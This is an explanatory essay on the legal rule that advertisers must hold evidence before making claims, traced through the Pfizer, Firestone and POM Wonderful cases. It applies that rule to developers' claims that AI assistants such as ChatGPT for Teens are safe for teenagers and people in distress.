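# Requiring Evidence for Claims That AI Assistants Are Safe for Vulnerable Users

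## The rule that sellers must hold evidence before they make a claim

Advertising substantiation is the legal requirement that a seller hold evidence for a factual claim about a product before making the claim publicly. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, established the general rule in 1972. The British advertising code similarly requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. Regulators developed the rule in cases about sunburn cream, painkillers and tyres. Some companies now present their AI assistants, products such as ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language, as safe or suitable for teenagers or people in emotional distress. A regulator who doubts such a claim can likewise ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim.

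Whether a seller held evidence for a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as safe for thirteen-year-olds and has tested nothing. A regulator trying to prove the claim false would have to show that the chatbot harms thirteen-year-olds, which could take years, and many children could be harmed in the meantime. But to prove the claim unsubstantiated, the regulator need only show that the company lacked adequate evidence on the day the advertisement ran. The company has still broken US law even if a careful study two years later finds the chatbot harmless.

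In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) took the view that an objective claim about a product also implies that the advertiser has a "reasonable basis" for it, meaning evidence good enough at the time to justify making the claim. Buyers would trust the claim less if they knew the advertiser had no such basis. An advertiser without one therefore misleads them about the evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true.

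An older line of cases about faked proof shows that the truth of a claim is separate from the proof offered for it. In a television commercial that the FTC condemned in 1961, Colgate-Palmolive appeared to spread its Rapid Shave cream on sandpaper and then shave it clean. The commercial actually showed loose sand on a sheet of plexiglas. Colgate argued that if the cream was as good as advertised, no buyer had lost anything. The Commission rejected this argument, and the Supreme Court sided with the Commission in 1965. Preston (1987) sorted the FTC's orders on tests and surveys in *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising*, and found that advertisers steadily moved from staging tests on screen to citing them, and later to making bare claims that only implied a test, with the FTC adapting its orders each time.

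### The sunburn case

The general rule came out of a dispute over Un-Burn, a Pfizer product. Television ads claimed that it "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". FTC staff objected that Pfizer had no well-controlled scientific studies to support these claims. They did not dispute the claims themselves, according to *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*, Armstrong's retrospective for the advertising industry's self-regulatory body.

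According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, Pfizer had tested the product's safety on animals and people, but it had run no human tests of pain relief before the campaign. Its evidence on pain relief came from injecting benzocaine, the active ingredient, into guinea pigs, and from clinical data showing that doctors had used benzocaine and menthol on sunburn for at least fifty years.

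The Commission announced its decision on 18 July 1972. It did not hold Pfizer to well-controlled studies, because the playful commercials had not deceived anyone about scientific testing, and it dismissed the complaint. The rule that bears Pfizer's name came from the opinion explaining the dismissal. The Commission wrote that an advertiser who makes a factual claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law, whether or not the claim is true. Hobbs, an attorney who helped draft the opinion, recalled it as a lasting shift in the burden of proof in false advertising cases.

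The Commission's argument was largely economic. A manufacturer can test a product once, but buyers who cannot rely on that test must each pay for the product and, in this case, test it on their own skin. The opinion called this an "economic gamble" that no consumer should have to take. Honest competitors also lose when untested claims draw their customers away. But evidence costs money, and a rule that demanded too much of it would keep true and useful claims off the market. *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012) describes the requirement as flexible from the beginning, because the FTC weighs the harm of allowing false claims against the harm of suppressing true ones. The FTC does this case by case, using six considerations that lawyers call the Pfizer factors.

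In a footnote to its opinion, the Commission warned that a manufacturer who relies on other firms' data has no reasonable basis for a claim unless the earlier tests used the identical combination of ingredients. On that view, fifty years of experience with benzocaine did not establish Un-Burn's effects. The Duke note, drawing on the same footnote, adds that Pfizer should have examined the product's effect on various skin types and on burns of different degrees. Both points apply to AI assistants, which also combine components and serve very different users.

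Some disputed the FTC's power to make such a rule. Senator Wheeler, who helped write the 1938 law that extended the agency's protection to consumers, had told the Senate that the agency could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly believed his rayon was the best in the world. The Duke note cited this as a sign that Congress meant legality to depend on truth. It also objected that an advertiser might weigh every factor carefully, and the FTC might then weigh them again and reach the opposite result. One commissioner dissented from the dismissal because it prevented an immediate court test of the new doctrine.

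The objection about power now matters much less in practice. The FTC reaffirmed the rule in a 1984 statement, which it attached to its decision against another drug company, Thompson Medical, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision. The complaint about unpredictability is harder to dismiss, particularly for a new kind of product, where experts have not agreed on which tests count.

The 1984 statement also broadened the rule's legal basis. Pfizer relied on the FTC's authority over unfair practices, while the later statement treats making a claim without a reasonable basis as both unfair and deceptive. It adds that an advertiser who mentions a level of support, with words such as "tests prove", must have at least that level. The FTC may consider evidence gathered after a claim was made when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the earlier evidence was as weak as it seemed,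 and how broad an order to impose. Late evidence can spare a company a complaint or narrow the order against it, but it does not cure the violation, and a company cannot build an entirely new case for its claim after the fact. These rules on late evidence do not apply when the charge is that a claim is false, because the date of the evidence does not matter in such a case.

### What makes a claim deceptive

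The substantiation rule is part of a wider law of deception, which the FTC (1983) summarised in a letter to a congressional committee and restated in much the same terms in FTC (2016). Deception has three elements. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, though the agency need not find anyone it actually misled. Second, the agency judges it from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use a product.

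The second element protects advertisers from liability for absurd readings of their claims. A baker who sells Danish pastry is not liable if a few people believe that all of it comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable without being the only one or the most common one, and a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is misleading. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the message. Its examples are children, the elderly and the terminally ill, the last of whom may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure.

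On the third element, the FTC presumes that certain kinds of information matter to buyers, including claims that significantly involve health or safety. People care whether a product will hurt them, and many would choose differently if they learned that it might. Because of the presumption, the agency doesn't need a survey to show that such a claim matters. The legal text *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* notes that a company may still try to rebut the presumption, though it would be hard to argue that parents do not care whether a chatbot is safe for their child.

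The FTC treated safety claims differently even before Pfizer. In 1963 it found a seller's claim that an inflatable swimming aid made the wearer "unsinkable" deceptive, and remarked in passing that an advertiser probably has a duty to make "reasonable inquiry" before any statement that could injure the user if false. Two months after the Pfizer decision, it went further and, over two dissents, required scientific tests to support Firestone's claim that a tyre was "safe".

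State attorneys general also police sellers' claims, under state consumer-protection laws that often resemble the federal one the FTC enforces. Private plaintiffs, including the families suing ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, bring claims under state law. In advertising cases, they usually have to prove that a statement is false or misleading, not merely unsupported. Abroad, bodies such as Britain's Advertising Standards Authority and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission apply their own rules on misleading claims.

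### The assistant and the model inside it

An AI assistant is a product built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever it receives, then trained further to make its continuations helpful. The developer adds written instructions that set the assistant's role and tone, filters that block some messages or replies, and an interface, which may include a memory of past conversations, an age check or parental controls. A companion chatbot is an assistant that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not the developer designed it for that.

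The same model can be used in a homework helper and a simulated boyfriend. One company may build the model and another the product, and either can change its part without changing the product's name. So a claim that is true of the model may not be true of the assistant. A filter may catch dangerous replies that the model would give on its own, and an instruction to stay in character as a devoted friend may lead to dangerous replies that it otherwise wouldn't give. The Un-Burn footnote applies here with almost no adjustment, since the model corresponds to the benzocaine and the assistant a parent buys corresponds to the cream.

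Developers usually rely on model evaluations as evidence. An evaluation gives a model or a product a set of inputs and scores its answers by a stated rule. For example, a tester might send a system 400 messages written in the voice of a fourteen-year-old, some of them hinting at self-harm. A clinician or a second model then marks each reply as acceptable if it gives no method of self-harm and directs the child toward help. If 388 replies pass, the score is 97%. That score measures how one version of the system handled those messages under that marking rule. How well it predicts the behavior of the assistant a child will use depends on how closely the test resembles the child's conversations and whether the tester ran the finished product or only the model.

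Vulnerable users are people who are more easily harmed or misled by a product or advertisement than the average adult is. In a 1964 toy case, the FTC adopted a description of children as "unqualified by age or experience" to suspect that a claim might be exaggerated. A person in a mental health crisis may act on a bad reply within minutes, while alone. Some older people live with failing memory or long isolation, though age alone does not make anyone vulnerable, and an adult's vulnerability can be temporary. Vulnerable users may believe a safety claim more readily than other people do, and may suffer more if it is wrong.

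Vulnerable users and their families are also badly placed to check whether an assistant is safe. The FTC is slower to act over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. An assistant may be free and used daily, but its safety is hard to judge. A parent can try twenty questions and see nothing wrong, because a serious failure may occur only once in several thousand conversations, after weeks of use.

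The first task in the FTC's policy on food advertising is to identify what the advertisement claims. Someone judging the words "safe for teenagers" has to begin there too, since "safe" might mean that the assistant uses clean language or that it will respond well to a suicidal child. The next step is to decide how much proof the claim needs. It is better to do this before reading the company's evidence, because a reviewer who has already seen the evidence is tempted to choose a standard that it meets. The reviewer can then weigh the evaluations and the studies of people against that standard, and allow, narrow or reject the claim. Enforcement is formally the last step, but a regulator often has to use its legal powers early to see the evidence at all.

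## Working out what a safety claim says and to whom

An express claim states its point directly, as in "this app blocks explicit images", so people rarely dispute its meaning. An implied claim is one that reasonable readers take from an advertisement as a whole, although no sentence states it. Suppose an advertisement shows a boy typing alone in his bedroom while his mother reads downstairs, above the words "homework help whenever he needs it". Many parents would conclude that they need not supervise a child using the product, so the company needs evidence for that message as well as for the homework help. *Claims Must Be Substantiated*, a guide for advertisers from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises companies to revise any claim if they cannot support every reasonable reading of it, including unintended ones.

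To find implied claims, the FTC looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", including pictures, layout and the order of phrases. If the meaning is still unclear, the agency asks for outside evidence, such as a consumer survey. It also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, so a marketing plan with the words "reassure parents" would be strong evidence that the seller was making a safety claim.

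An advertisement can make a safety claim without mentioning safety. The FTC treats the sale of a product as an implied statement that it is fit for the purpose it is sold for. A company that sells a homework helper for thirteen-year-olds therefore implies that they can use it for homework, and arguably that doing so will not endanger them.

### Reading the claim as its audience does

The FTC reads an advertisement as its target group would. This can help a seller, for example when the agency judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. It usually works against a seller who advertises to children because, as the FTC has explained, a reading that would be unreasonable for an adult may be reasonable for a child.

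A claim about a product for teenagers usually has two audiences, parents and the teenagers themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for users under 18 with "stronger built-in safety protections". A mother may take those words to mean that her daughter can use it unsupervised. The daughter, who learns about the safety features when she first opens the app, may assume that any advice it gives is safe to follow. If both readings are reasonable, OpenAI needs evidence for both.

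Claims aimed at people in distress are harder to identify, because companies seldom address this audience openly. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI describes advertisements in which ChatGPT creates self-care plans, and posts that promote it for managing health care. These address the general public but are likely to appeal to people who are unwell. The FTC's rule covers a practice that "affects or is directed primarily to" a group, which leaves room for dispute about an advertisement that reaches everyone. A reviewer can learn more by asking which search terms and audience categories the company paid for, since paying to appear beside searches for "feeling hopeless" shows that the company is targeting people in distress.

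### The Firestone "Safe Tire" case

Firestone, an American tyre maker, ran its "Safe Tire" advertisements from December 1967 to May 1968. They promised buyers a safe tyre whatever price they paid, and described personal inspections and "rugged tests" far beyond any driving condition. The FTC challenged them together with a second Firestone advertisement, for a tyre that would "stop 25% quicker", and ruled against both in 1972. Firestone appealed to the Sixth Circuit and lost in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973).

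The Commission found two implied claims in the "Safe Tire" advertisement. The first was that every tyre left the factory free of defects. This was false by Firestone's own admission, because the company had formally agreed during the case that no manufacturer could ensure it, even with the best methods known. The second was that the tyres were safe under all conditions of use. The advertisement mentioned no limits, although a tyre's safety depends on its air pressure, its wear and the weight of the vehicle.

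Firestone replied that "safe" meant only that it had done everything humanly and technically possible. In its own survey of tyre buyers, a large majority took the advertisement to mean something less than absolute safety. But 15.3% thought either that every tyre was absolutely safe however they used it or that every tyre was free of defects. The court wrote that it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if the advertisement misled 15% of the public, or even 10%. The FTC later described the test as whether a practice misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers.

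Neither percentage is a fixed threshold. By law, the court had to accept the Commission's factual findings if evidence supported them. The court's opinion mentions no comparison group in the survey, and some people will choose "absolutely safe" whatever advertisement they have seen. A survey about an AI assistant should therefore show some parents the real advertisement and others a version without the safety wording, then measure the difference in their answers.

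No test could have supported the "Safe Tire" advertisement as the FTC read it, but the second advertisement failed because Firestone had tested too little. Firestone had compared its Wide Oval tyre with its own standard-width tyre in ten runs on one day, at 15 miles an hour on wet, smooth concrete. The Wide Oval's average stopping distance was 53.2 feet, 29.8% shorter than the standard tyre's 75.8 feet. The Commission objected that Firestone had tested one surface and then advertised the result for all roads and weather, though it did not criticise the measurements themselves. The judges were tempted to add that Firestone had tested only one speed.

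The FTC's expert, Brenner, had used five surfaces and about 65 sets of tyres to try to develop a traction standard, and had tested spin-outs on curves as well as stopping distances. Brenner seemed to accept that a tyre that stopped sooner on a wet surface would also stop sooner on a dry one, but not that any single surface could represent driving conditions nationwide. The judges wrote that they were "by no means sure" the advertised figure was wrong, but they upheld the FTC because Firestone lacked the tests to support such a broad claim.

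The order barred Firestone from calling its tyres "The Safe Tire" or anything similar. Any other safety claim had to include a clear notice nearby that conditions of use affect a tyre's safety. Firestone also needed competent scientific tests to support any claim about safety or performance, and had to keep the data available for inspection for three years after it last used the claim.

A developer that calls an assistant "safe" is in a similar position. It cannot guarantee every reply, because users can type anything and a model may answer the same message differently each time. If a significant minority of parents take "safe for teenagers" as a guarantee, more testing will not help, and the developer has to change the wording. Parents may well read the claim less literally, since nobody expects that children will never fall in a safe playground. Even then, the developer needs evidence that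 covers the ways teenagers actually use the product, including both single questions and long conversations.

The claim becomes testable once a reviewer writes down who the user is, which version of the product the claim covers, how people use it, which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. On the less literal reading, "safe for teenagers" might become "Users aged 13 to 17 who talk to the current teen version daily for months are no more likely to come to serious harm than similar teenagers who do not use it." A study could disprove this claim, which it could not do if the claim said only "safe."

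### Puffery, factual claims and claims of proof

Puffery, vague praise that nobody would take as fact, needs no evidence. The FTC generally does not challenge it, or honest opinions about matters such as taste and appearance. But exaggerating a claim does not make it puffery. One company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that no buyer took the phrase literally. The FTC answered that, alongside the company's other exaggerated claims, the phrase would lead buyers to believe the antenna was better than others. In Firestone, the court accepted that the "Safe Tire" advertisement contained some puffing but still found the ad deceptive.

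The slogan "Built with safety in mind" on OpenAI's parental-controls page is a borderline safety claim. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* reports that the state's complaint opens with a screenshot of the page and that its first sentence is "Not so." Taken alone, the slogan describes an attitude that almost any company could claim. But parents use this page to decide whether and how their child will use ChatGPT, which makes the slogan easier to read as a statement that the product is safe.

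A factual claim is one that evidence could confirm or refute. "Parents can set quiet hours" is factual, and anyone with a linked account can check it in a minute. "The notifications reach parents in time to help" is factual too, but much harder to check.

An establishment claim, such as "clinically proven", goes further and suggests a certain level of proof, which the company must then have. A picture can also suggest such proof, and Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a doctor handing infant formula to a patient. Numbers and comparisons can do the same. The court in Firestone thought it entirely reasonable to infer scientific tests from "25% quicker".

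A phrase such as "industry-leading age-specific protections" is hard to classify. "Industry-leading" may be puffery when it describes a company's spirit of innovation, but when it describes protections for children, a parent could take it to mean that someone has compared the product's protections with its rivals' and found them better. The company would then need such a comparison, using current versions of the rival products, and would have to repeat it as those products changed.

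### What developers currently claim

OpenAI's wording has varied in strength. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) offered "notifications to keep teens safe" and invited parents to choose settings for "a safe, age-appropriate experience". Four months later, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) made a narrower promise of "additional safeguards to reduce exposure" to sensitive or potentially harmful content. The ChatGPT for Teens launch used similarly careful words. Yet a company LinkedIn post that was online in June 2026, reproduced in Florida's complaint, carried the message that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default".

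People reading quickly can mistake a carefully qualified claim for an absolute one. On the day of the launch, Ortutay (2026) reported the news under the headline *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*. OpenAI did not write the headline, and one headline cannot show what the public believes, but it is some evidence that people may hear "reduce exposure" as "doesn't talk about".

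A safety claim can also be an age rating, a statement about testing, or an assurance to parents and minors. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states suing OpenAI object to the 12+ and 13+ age classifications it claimed for its app. *About our SID activities*, a page on Better Internet for Kids, a European site about children's online safety, includes a statement from OpenAI about its testing. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government) reports that Kentucky is suing Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, alleging that the company told parents and minors the service was safe and age-appropriate.

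The table lists eight such statements, how a parent would probably understand each one, and the contrary reading a developer might offer in reply. The last column gives what would have to be true for the statement to be true as the parent understands it.

| Statement | Likely meaning to a parent | Contrary reading | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content (OpenAI's teen launch) | My child will see much less harmful content than an adult user would | OpenAI intended a reduction and promised no result | The finished teen product gives far fewer harmful replies than the adult one |
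| "Helps keep teens safe by default" (LinkedIn post in the Florida Attorney General's complaint) | My child is protected even if I do nothing | Some protections start switched on and may help | The system recognises nearly all teenagers, and its protections prevent serious harm in ordinary use |
| Settings for "a safe, age-appropriate experience" (OpenAI on parental controls) | Once I have chosen the settings, ChatGPT is safe for my child | The settings are tools, and parents judge what is safe | The settings work as described, and a teenager cannot easily get round them |
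| Principles "informed by developmental science and guidance from experts" (OpenAI's teen launch) | Specialists in child development approve of the product | OpenAI consulted research and experts while writing its rules | Qualified experts advised on the main risks, OpenAI followed the advice, and the product obeys the rules |
| 12+ or 13+ app rating (Bernard and Hendrix) | A child of that age can use the app alone | The rating covers types of content, such as violence | Children of that age can use the app unsupervised without serious risk |
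| "Rigorously test our models, both internally and with independent experts" (Better Internet for Kids) | Outsiders tested what my child uses, and it passed | Outsiders tested some models for some risks | Independent testers examined the current product for risks to children and found it acceptable |
| Safety is "core to our mission" (OpenAI's site, in the Florida Attorney General's complaint) | OpenAI puts safety before growth when they conflict | This is a statement of values that no test could confirm | Spending and launch decisions show that safety has prevailed in such conflicts |
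| Character.AI is safe and age-appropriate for minors (Kentucky's allegation, in Bloomberg Government) | My child can form attachments to the characters without harm | The company filters adult content | Minors do not suffer serious psychological harm from long use, and characters do not pass themselves off as real people |

The words "designed to" matter most in the first statement. Read literally, they describe what OpenAI's staff intended, and internal documents would be enough to support them. But parents choose a product for its results. The statement also leaves out the size of the reduction. A drop from ten harmful replies in a thousand to nine would satisfy the literal wording, though few parents would think it worth advertising. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested the product and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens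 an unacceptable risk*).

The words "by default" make the claim depend on how well OpenAI's system estimates age, as well as on how well the protections work. OpenAI places people in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A fifteen-year-old who claims to be nineteen, and whose messages look like an adult's, may never receive the protections.

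An accurate age rating can still mislead. App stores generally assign ratings based on a developer's answers about an app's content, such as whether it contains violence or sexual material. These categories suit a game, where the developer decides in advance what players will see. A parent considering a chatbot may most want to know how months of private conversation could affect a child, and the categories are much less useful for judging that.

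### Company-wide claims, system cards and policy posts

Some safety claims are about the developer itself. If a company calls itself a "safe" AI company, one parent might take this to mean that its products rarely hurt anyone, and another that it would delay a profitable launch over a safety concern. Firestone's slogan also applied the word "safe" to a whole brand, and the FTC's order covered every tyre the company sold under any name.

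General mission statements are probably close to puffery on their own, but they become easier to check when a company adds details. The eight states suing OpenAI say it did not fulfil a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. A regulator can compare that pledge with company records, but cannot check in the same way whether safety is "core". California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit as accusing the company of deceptive safety claims.

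Companies make many of these statements in documents that do not look like advertisements, such as system cards, which are developers' published reports on a model's abilities, risks and test results. A document's label does not settle whether its statements are commercial speech. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* takes its factors for deciding this from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The factors include whether the message refers to a specific product, whether it describes features such as health effects, and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

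A system card can be seen as marketing because it names a product, describes its risks, and comes from a company with an economic interest in how people receive it. But its main readers are researchers, and it often reports results that a marketing department would leave out. The case for treating it as marketing is much stronger when the company uses it to sell the product. The ChatGPT for Teens launch page links to the system cards and describes new tests in them that "show how our models perform against teen-specific standards". A parent could reasonably conclude that the tests support the safety claims elsewhere on the page. The page therefore makes an establishment claim, which the results in the cards need to support.

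Policy posts also need to be read in context. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) argues that young people should have access to AI in ways that are "safe, age-appropriate" and supportive of healthy development. It calls for an international institute and describes what companies ought to do, so it is mainly a political argument, despite the "Try ChatGPT" link at the top of the page. The parental-controls announcement used the same two adjectives about a feature that parents could switch on that day, so it is much more clearly a claim about a product.

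### When a disclaimer or an age limit works

A disclaimer corrects a false impression if it appears where people read the claim and limits it in words they understand. Firestone's order, for example, required a warning about conditions of use next to any safety claim. A developer could write, directly under its headline, "Our filters miss some messages about self-harm, especially in long conversations." The developer would lose some customers, but it could support the remaining claim.

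Disclaimers that are less prominent than the claim they qualify often fail to correct it. The FTC warns that accurate text may not cure a false headline, because many people read only the headline, and that fine print or a formulaic notice may not be enough either. If a misleading advertisement brings a customer to a product, the seller may have broken the law even if it tells the customer the truth before the sale. A notice inside a chatbot that its answers may contain mistakes therefore does little to correct an advertisement that a parent saw a week earlier. The notice also concerns only accuracy, so a parent would not learn from it that the assistant might respond badly to a suicidal child.

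The FTC also considers how familiar the public is with a product. Drivers in 1968 had decades of experience with worn and underinflated tyres, and the agency still required Firestone to mention the limits. Parents have had only a few years to learn how chatbots fail, so a developer can rely even less on what they already know.

An age limit in the terms of service can qualify a safety claim only for children below that age. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and older, and that those under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. This helps the company if someone objects that it never tested the product with nine-year-olds, provided that its advertising does not show or address them. It helps less if the company knows that many younger children use the product anyway, and the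 Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of users are under 13. A parent who reads "13 and older" is likely to take it as a sign that the product suits a thirteen-year-old.

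## Deciding how much proof a safety claim needs

If a company advertises its assistant as "suitable for teenagers" without mentioning a particular level of proof, the FTC uses the six Pfizer factors to decide how much evidence the company should have had. The agency's policy statement on homeopathic drugs, published in the Federal Register (2016), lists them as the type of claim, the type of product, the consequences of a false claim, the benefits of a truthful one, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts believe is reasonable. The factors have no set weights, so two careful reviewers can apply them to the same product and disagree.

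### The six factors applied to an assistant for teenagers

A claim that buyers cannot easily check needs stronger evidence. The FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (December 2022) puts claims about conditions that naturally come and go in this group, because a buyer who recovers cannot tell whether the product helped. The claim that a chatbot is "suitable for teenagers" is just as hard to check. Teenagers' moods change for many reasons, so a mother whose daughter becomes withdrawn after two months of using a chatbot cannot tell whether it contributed.

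The type of product matters because the FTC generally expects a relatively high level of scientific support for anything related to health or safety. It makes more sense to classify an AI assistant by its foreseeable uses than by what its maker calls it. When a student uses a general-purpose assistant for algebra, a developer can fairly say it is closer to a search engine than to a medicine. But the same assistant also answers a fifteen-year-old who writes about wanting to die, and a company that markets to teenagers can expect some of them to use it this way.

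True claims of suitability would help parents choose safer products and give developers a commercial reason to build them. The FTC often weighs this benefit together with the cost of testing. Some tests of an assistant are cheap by the standards of drug research, since a developer can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight. A study that follows real teenagers for six months costs far more, and the developer may replace the model before the study ends. FTC staff accept cost as a reason for some leniency, but not as a reason to allow claims without evidence.

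Buyers of Un-Burn risked a few dollars and a painful evening. A false safety claim about an assistant can do much more damage, both through the assistant's replies and because people trust the claim. Parents may stop supervising, or a teenager may confide in the assistant instead of an adult. FTC staff describe a similar danger in medicine, where a patient who believes an unproven claim may forgo a better treatment. Even rare failures add up when an assistant has many users. If a million teenagers each have one conversation a day, and one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, that is ten serious failures a day.

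Expert testimony often determines how much evidence a court requires for a claim. *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules*, a critique by the law firm Keller and Heckman, describes judges who relied on such testimony to require clinical trials for products that claimed to cause weight loss or reverse grey hair. It also points to several recent cases in which the FTC failed to convince the court. With an AI assistant, the parties would first argue over which experts to ask. Child psychiatrists know how suicidal teenagers behave, and engineers know how language models fail, but neither group can judge the whole claim alone. The FTC defers heavily to standards set by government agencies or leading scientific bodies, but no standard for teenagers' chatbots is yet as authoritative as the rules for drug trials are in medicine.

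Overall, these factors support a demanding standard for the claim "suitable for teenagers". The value of a true claim and the cost of long studies are reasons to accept good evidence that falls short of certainty, but not to accept tests of only the model or only adults.

### The 2022 health guidance and its critics

The 2022 guidance covers any health-related product, including apps. Claims about their benefits or safety need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". FTC staff define this as tests, analyses, research or studies that experts in the relevant condition have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality and quantity, considered alongside all other relevant research.

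A similar standard might apply to a homework assistant's safety claims even though the assistant may not count as a health product. In its homeopathy statement, the FTC said it usually applies almost the same standard to "health, safety, or efficacy claims", and one of the precedents it cited concerned a braking device for cars.

For claims about health benefits, staff "as a general matter" expect a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to the product or a comparison so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the product. Where possible, neither participants nor researchers should know who received what. The result should be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, and large enough to matter to someone's health. Researchers should also choose their outcomes in advance and report all of them. In one of the staff's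 examples, a company tests a brain-stimulation device for depression on eight measures and finds an improvement on one. The company cannot use that result because one success in eight may well be luck.

The sentence about trials refers only to benefits. For safety claims, staff ask for studies large and long enough to detect side effects. Their example is an energy drink that claims to increase alertness "safely". Its maker has good studies showing that each of the drink's two stimulants is safe alone. As with Un-Burn's ingredients, those studies may not be enough, and the maker needs a study of the drink itself if experts would generally require one. Staff expect even sellers who never mention safety to disclose some serious risks, for example that an ingredient raises blood pressure over time.

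According to the staff, advertisers often have valid studies that do not support their claims. The staff advise companies to check whether a study tested the same product, used in the same way, on the kind of people the advertisement addresses, and whether it measured the advertised result. For example, studies showing that a tea sharpens the minds of people with poor circulation to the brain do not show that it helps healthy adults. Similarly, testing an assistant with adults provides only weak evidence about its safety for thirteen-year-olds.

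Lawyers for industry objected within a day. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* accused the staff of replacing a flexible test with a near-universal demand for trials, without asking for public comment. The firm was then defending a supplement company, Quincy Bioscience, against the FTC. It cited a court's ruling for Bayer over digestive-health claims, although Bayer was under an order with the same definition of evidence. Another commentary, on the legal site JD Supra, preferred the agency's 1998 guide, which required evidence that experts in the field would generally consider adequate. In *FTC's New Health Claims Guidance*, written for the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, Ugurlayan noted that the Pfizer factors remained but that the staff no longer described the standard as flexible.

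FTC staff still accept high-quality observational studies if experts consider them a fair substitute and a trial is not feasible. One of the staff's examples is an eyesight supplement, for which a trial would take at least ten years. Kelley Drye therefore overstated the change when it wrote that trials were now the only evidence that would suffice. But the firm was right that the guidance is not law, as the staff state in its preface. If a company disputes the standard, the FTC has to prove what experts would require.

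In September 2023 Christine DeLorme, an FTC attorney, told an industry conference that "there are certainly cases where you don't need RCTs" (randomised controlled trials). NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* also quotes an agency spokesperson, who said experts require at least one trial for claims about serious diseases but might not for some other health claims.

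The dispute continued in June 2025, when the Alliance for Natural Health USA's *Petition for Issuance of Orders Limiting FTC Enforcement Discretion* (2025) asked the FTC to change its burdens of proof in cases about health products. Xlear, a company that joined the petition, also sued for a declaration that the FTC Act requires companies neither to have evidence before making a claim nor to run trials. LexBlog's *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* (2026) reported in August that the suit had failed.

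The FTC's current leaders have kept the standard for products aimed at young people. In April 2026 the agency accused TruHeight of deceptively advertising supplements as making children and teenagers taller. According to NutraIngredients' *FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims* (2026), the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected that the company had relied on a single self-sponsored study with "substantial flaws". In a footnote to their joint statement, Ferguson and Meador (2026) left open whether one company-sponsored study could ever be enough. TruHeight and its two principals agreed to pay $750,000. The FTC order requires them to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims about safety and side effects as well as benefits.

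### POM Wonderful and the limits of a trial requirement

In *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, a federal appeals court in Washington considered when the FTC may insist on clinical trials. Between 2003 and 2010, POM Wonderful advertised that its pomegranate juice and supplements could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The company could cite over a hundred studies, on which it had spent more than $35 million. Srinivasan (2015), writing for the court, compared that research with the advertisements.

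POM based its heart disease claims on a study of ten patients who drank the juice and nine who did not. The study reported that a measure of plaque in the arteries fell by up to 30% among the drinkers. Two larger randomised trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then found no significant difference. POM kept advertising the 30% figure, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009.

The prostate study followed 46 men without a comparison group. All of them had already had surgery or another treatment for their cancer, which commonly slows the rise of the marker the study measured. The erectile dysfunction study gave 53 men both the juice and a placebo drink at different times. On a validated fifteen-question scale, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 72% of the time. The figure was 5.8% on a single unvalidated question, narrowly missing the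 usual 5% threshold. POM publicised only the single-question result.

In 2013 the FTC found 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items deceptive. It ordered the company to have at least two randomised trials before claiming that any food, drug or supplement treated or prevented a disease. POM argued that this was too onerous for food. The court upheld the requirement for a trial, because medical researchers had testified that only a trial could establish that POM's juice caused the benefit. POM could have avoided the expense by claiming less and clearly disclosing the limits of its research. Words such as "promising" and "preliminary" were not enough, because the FTC thought readers would take them as praise.

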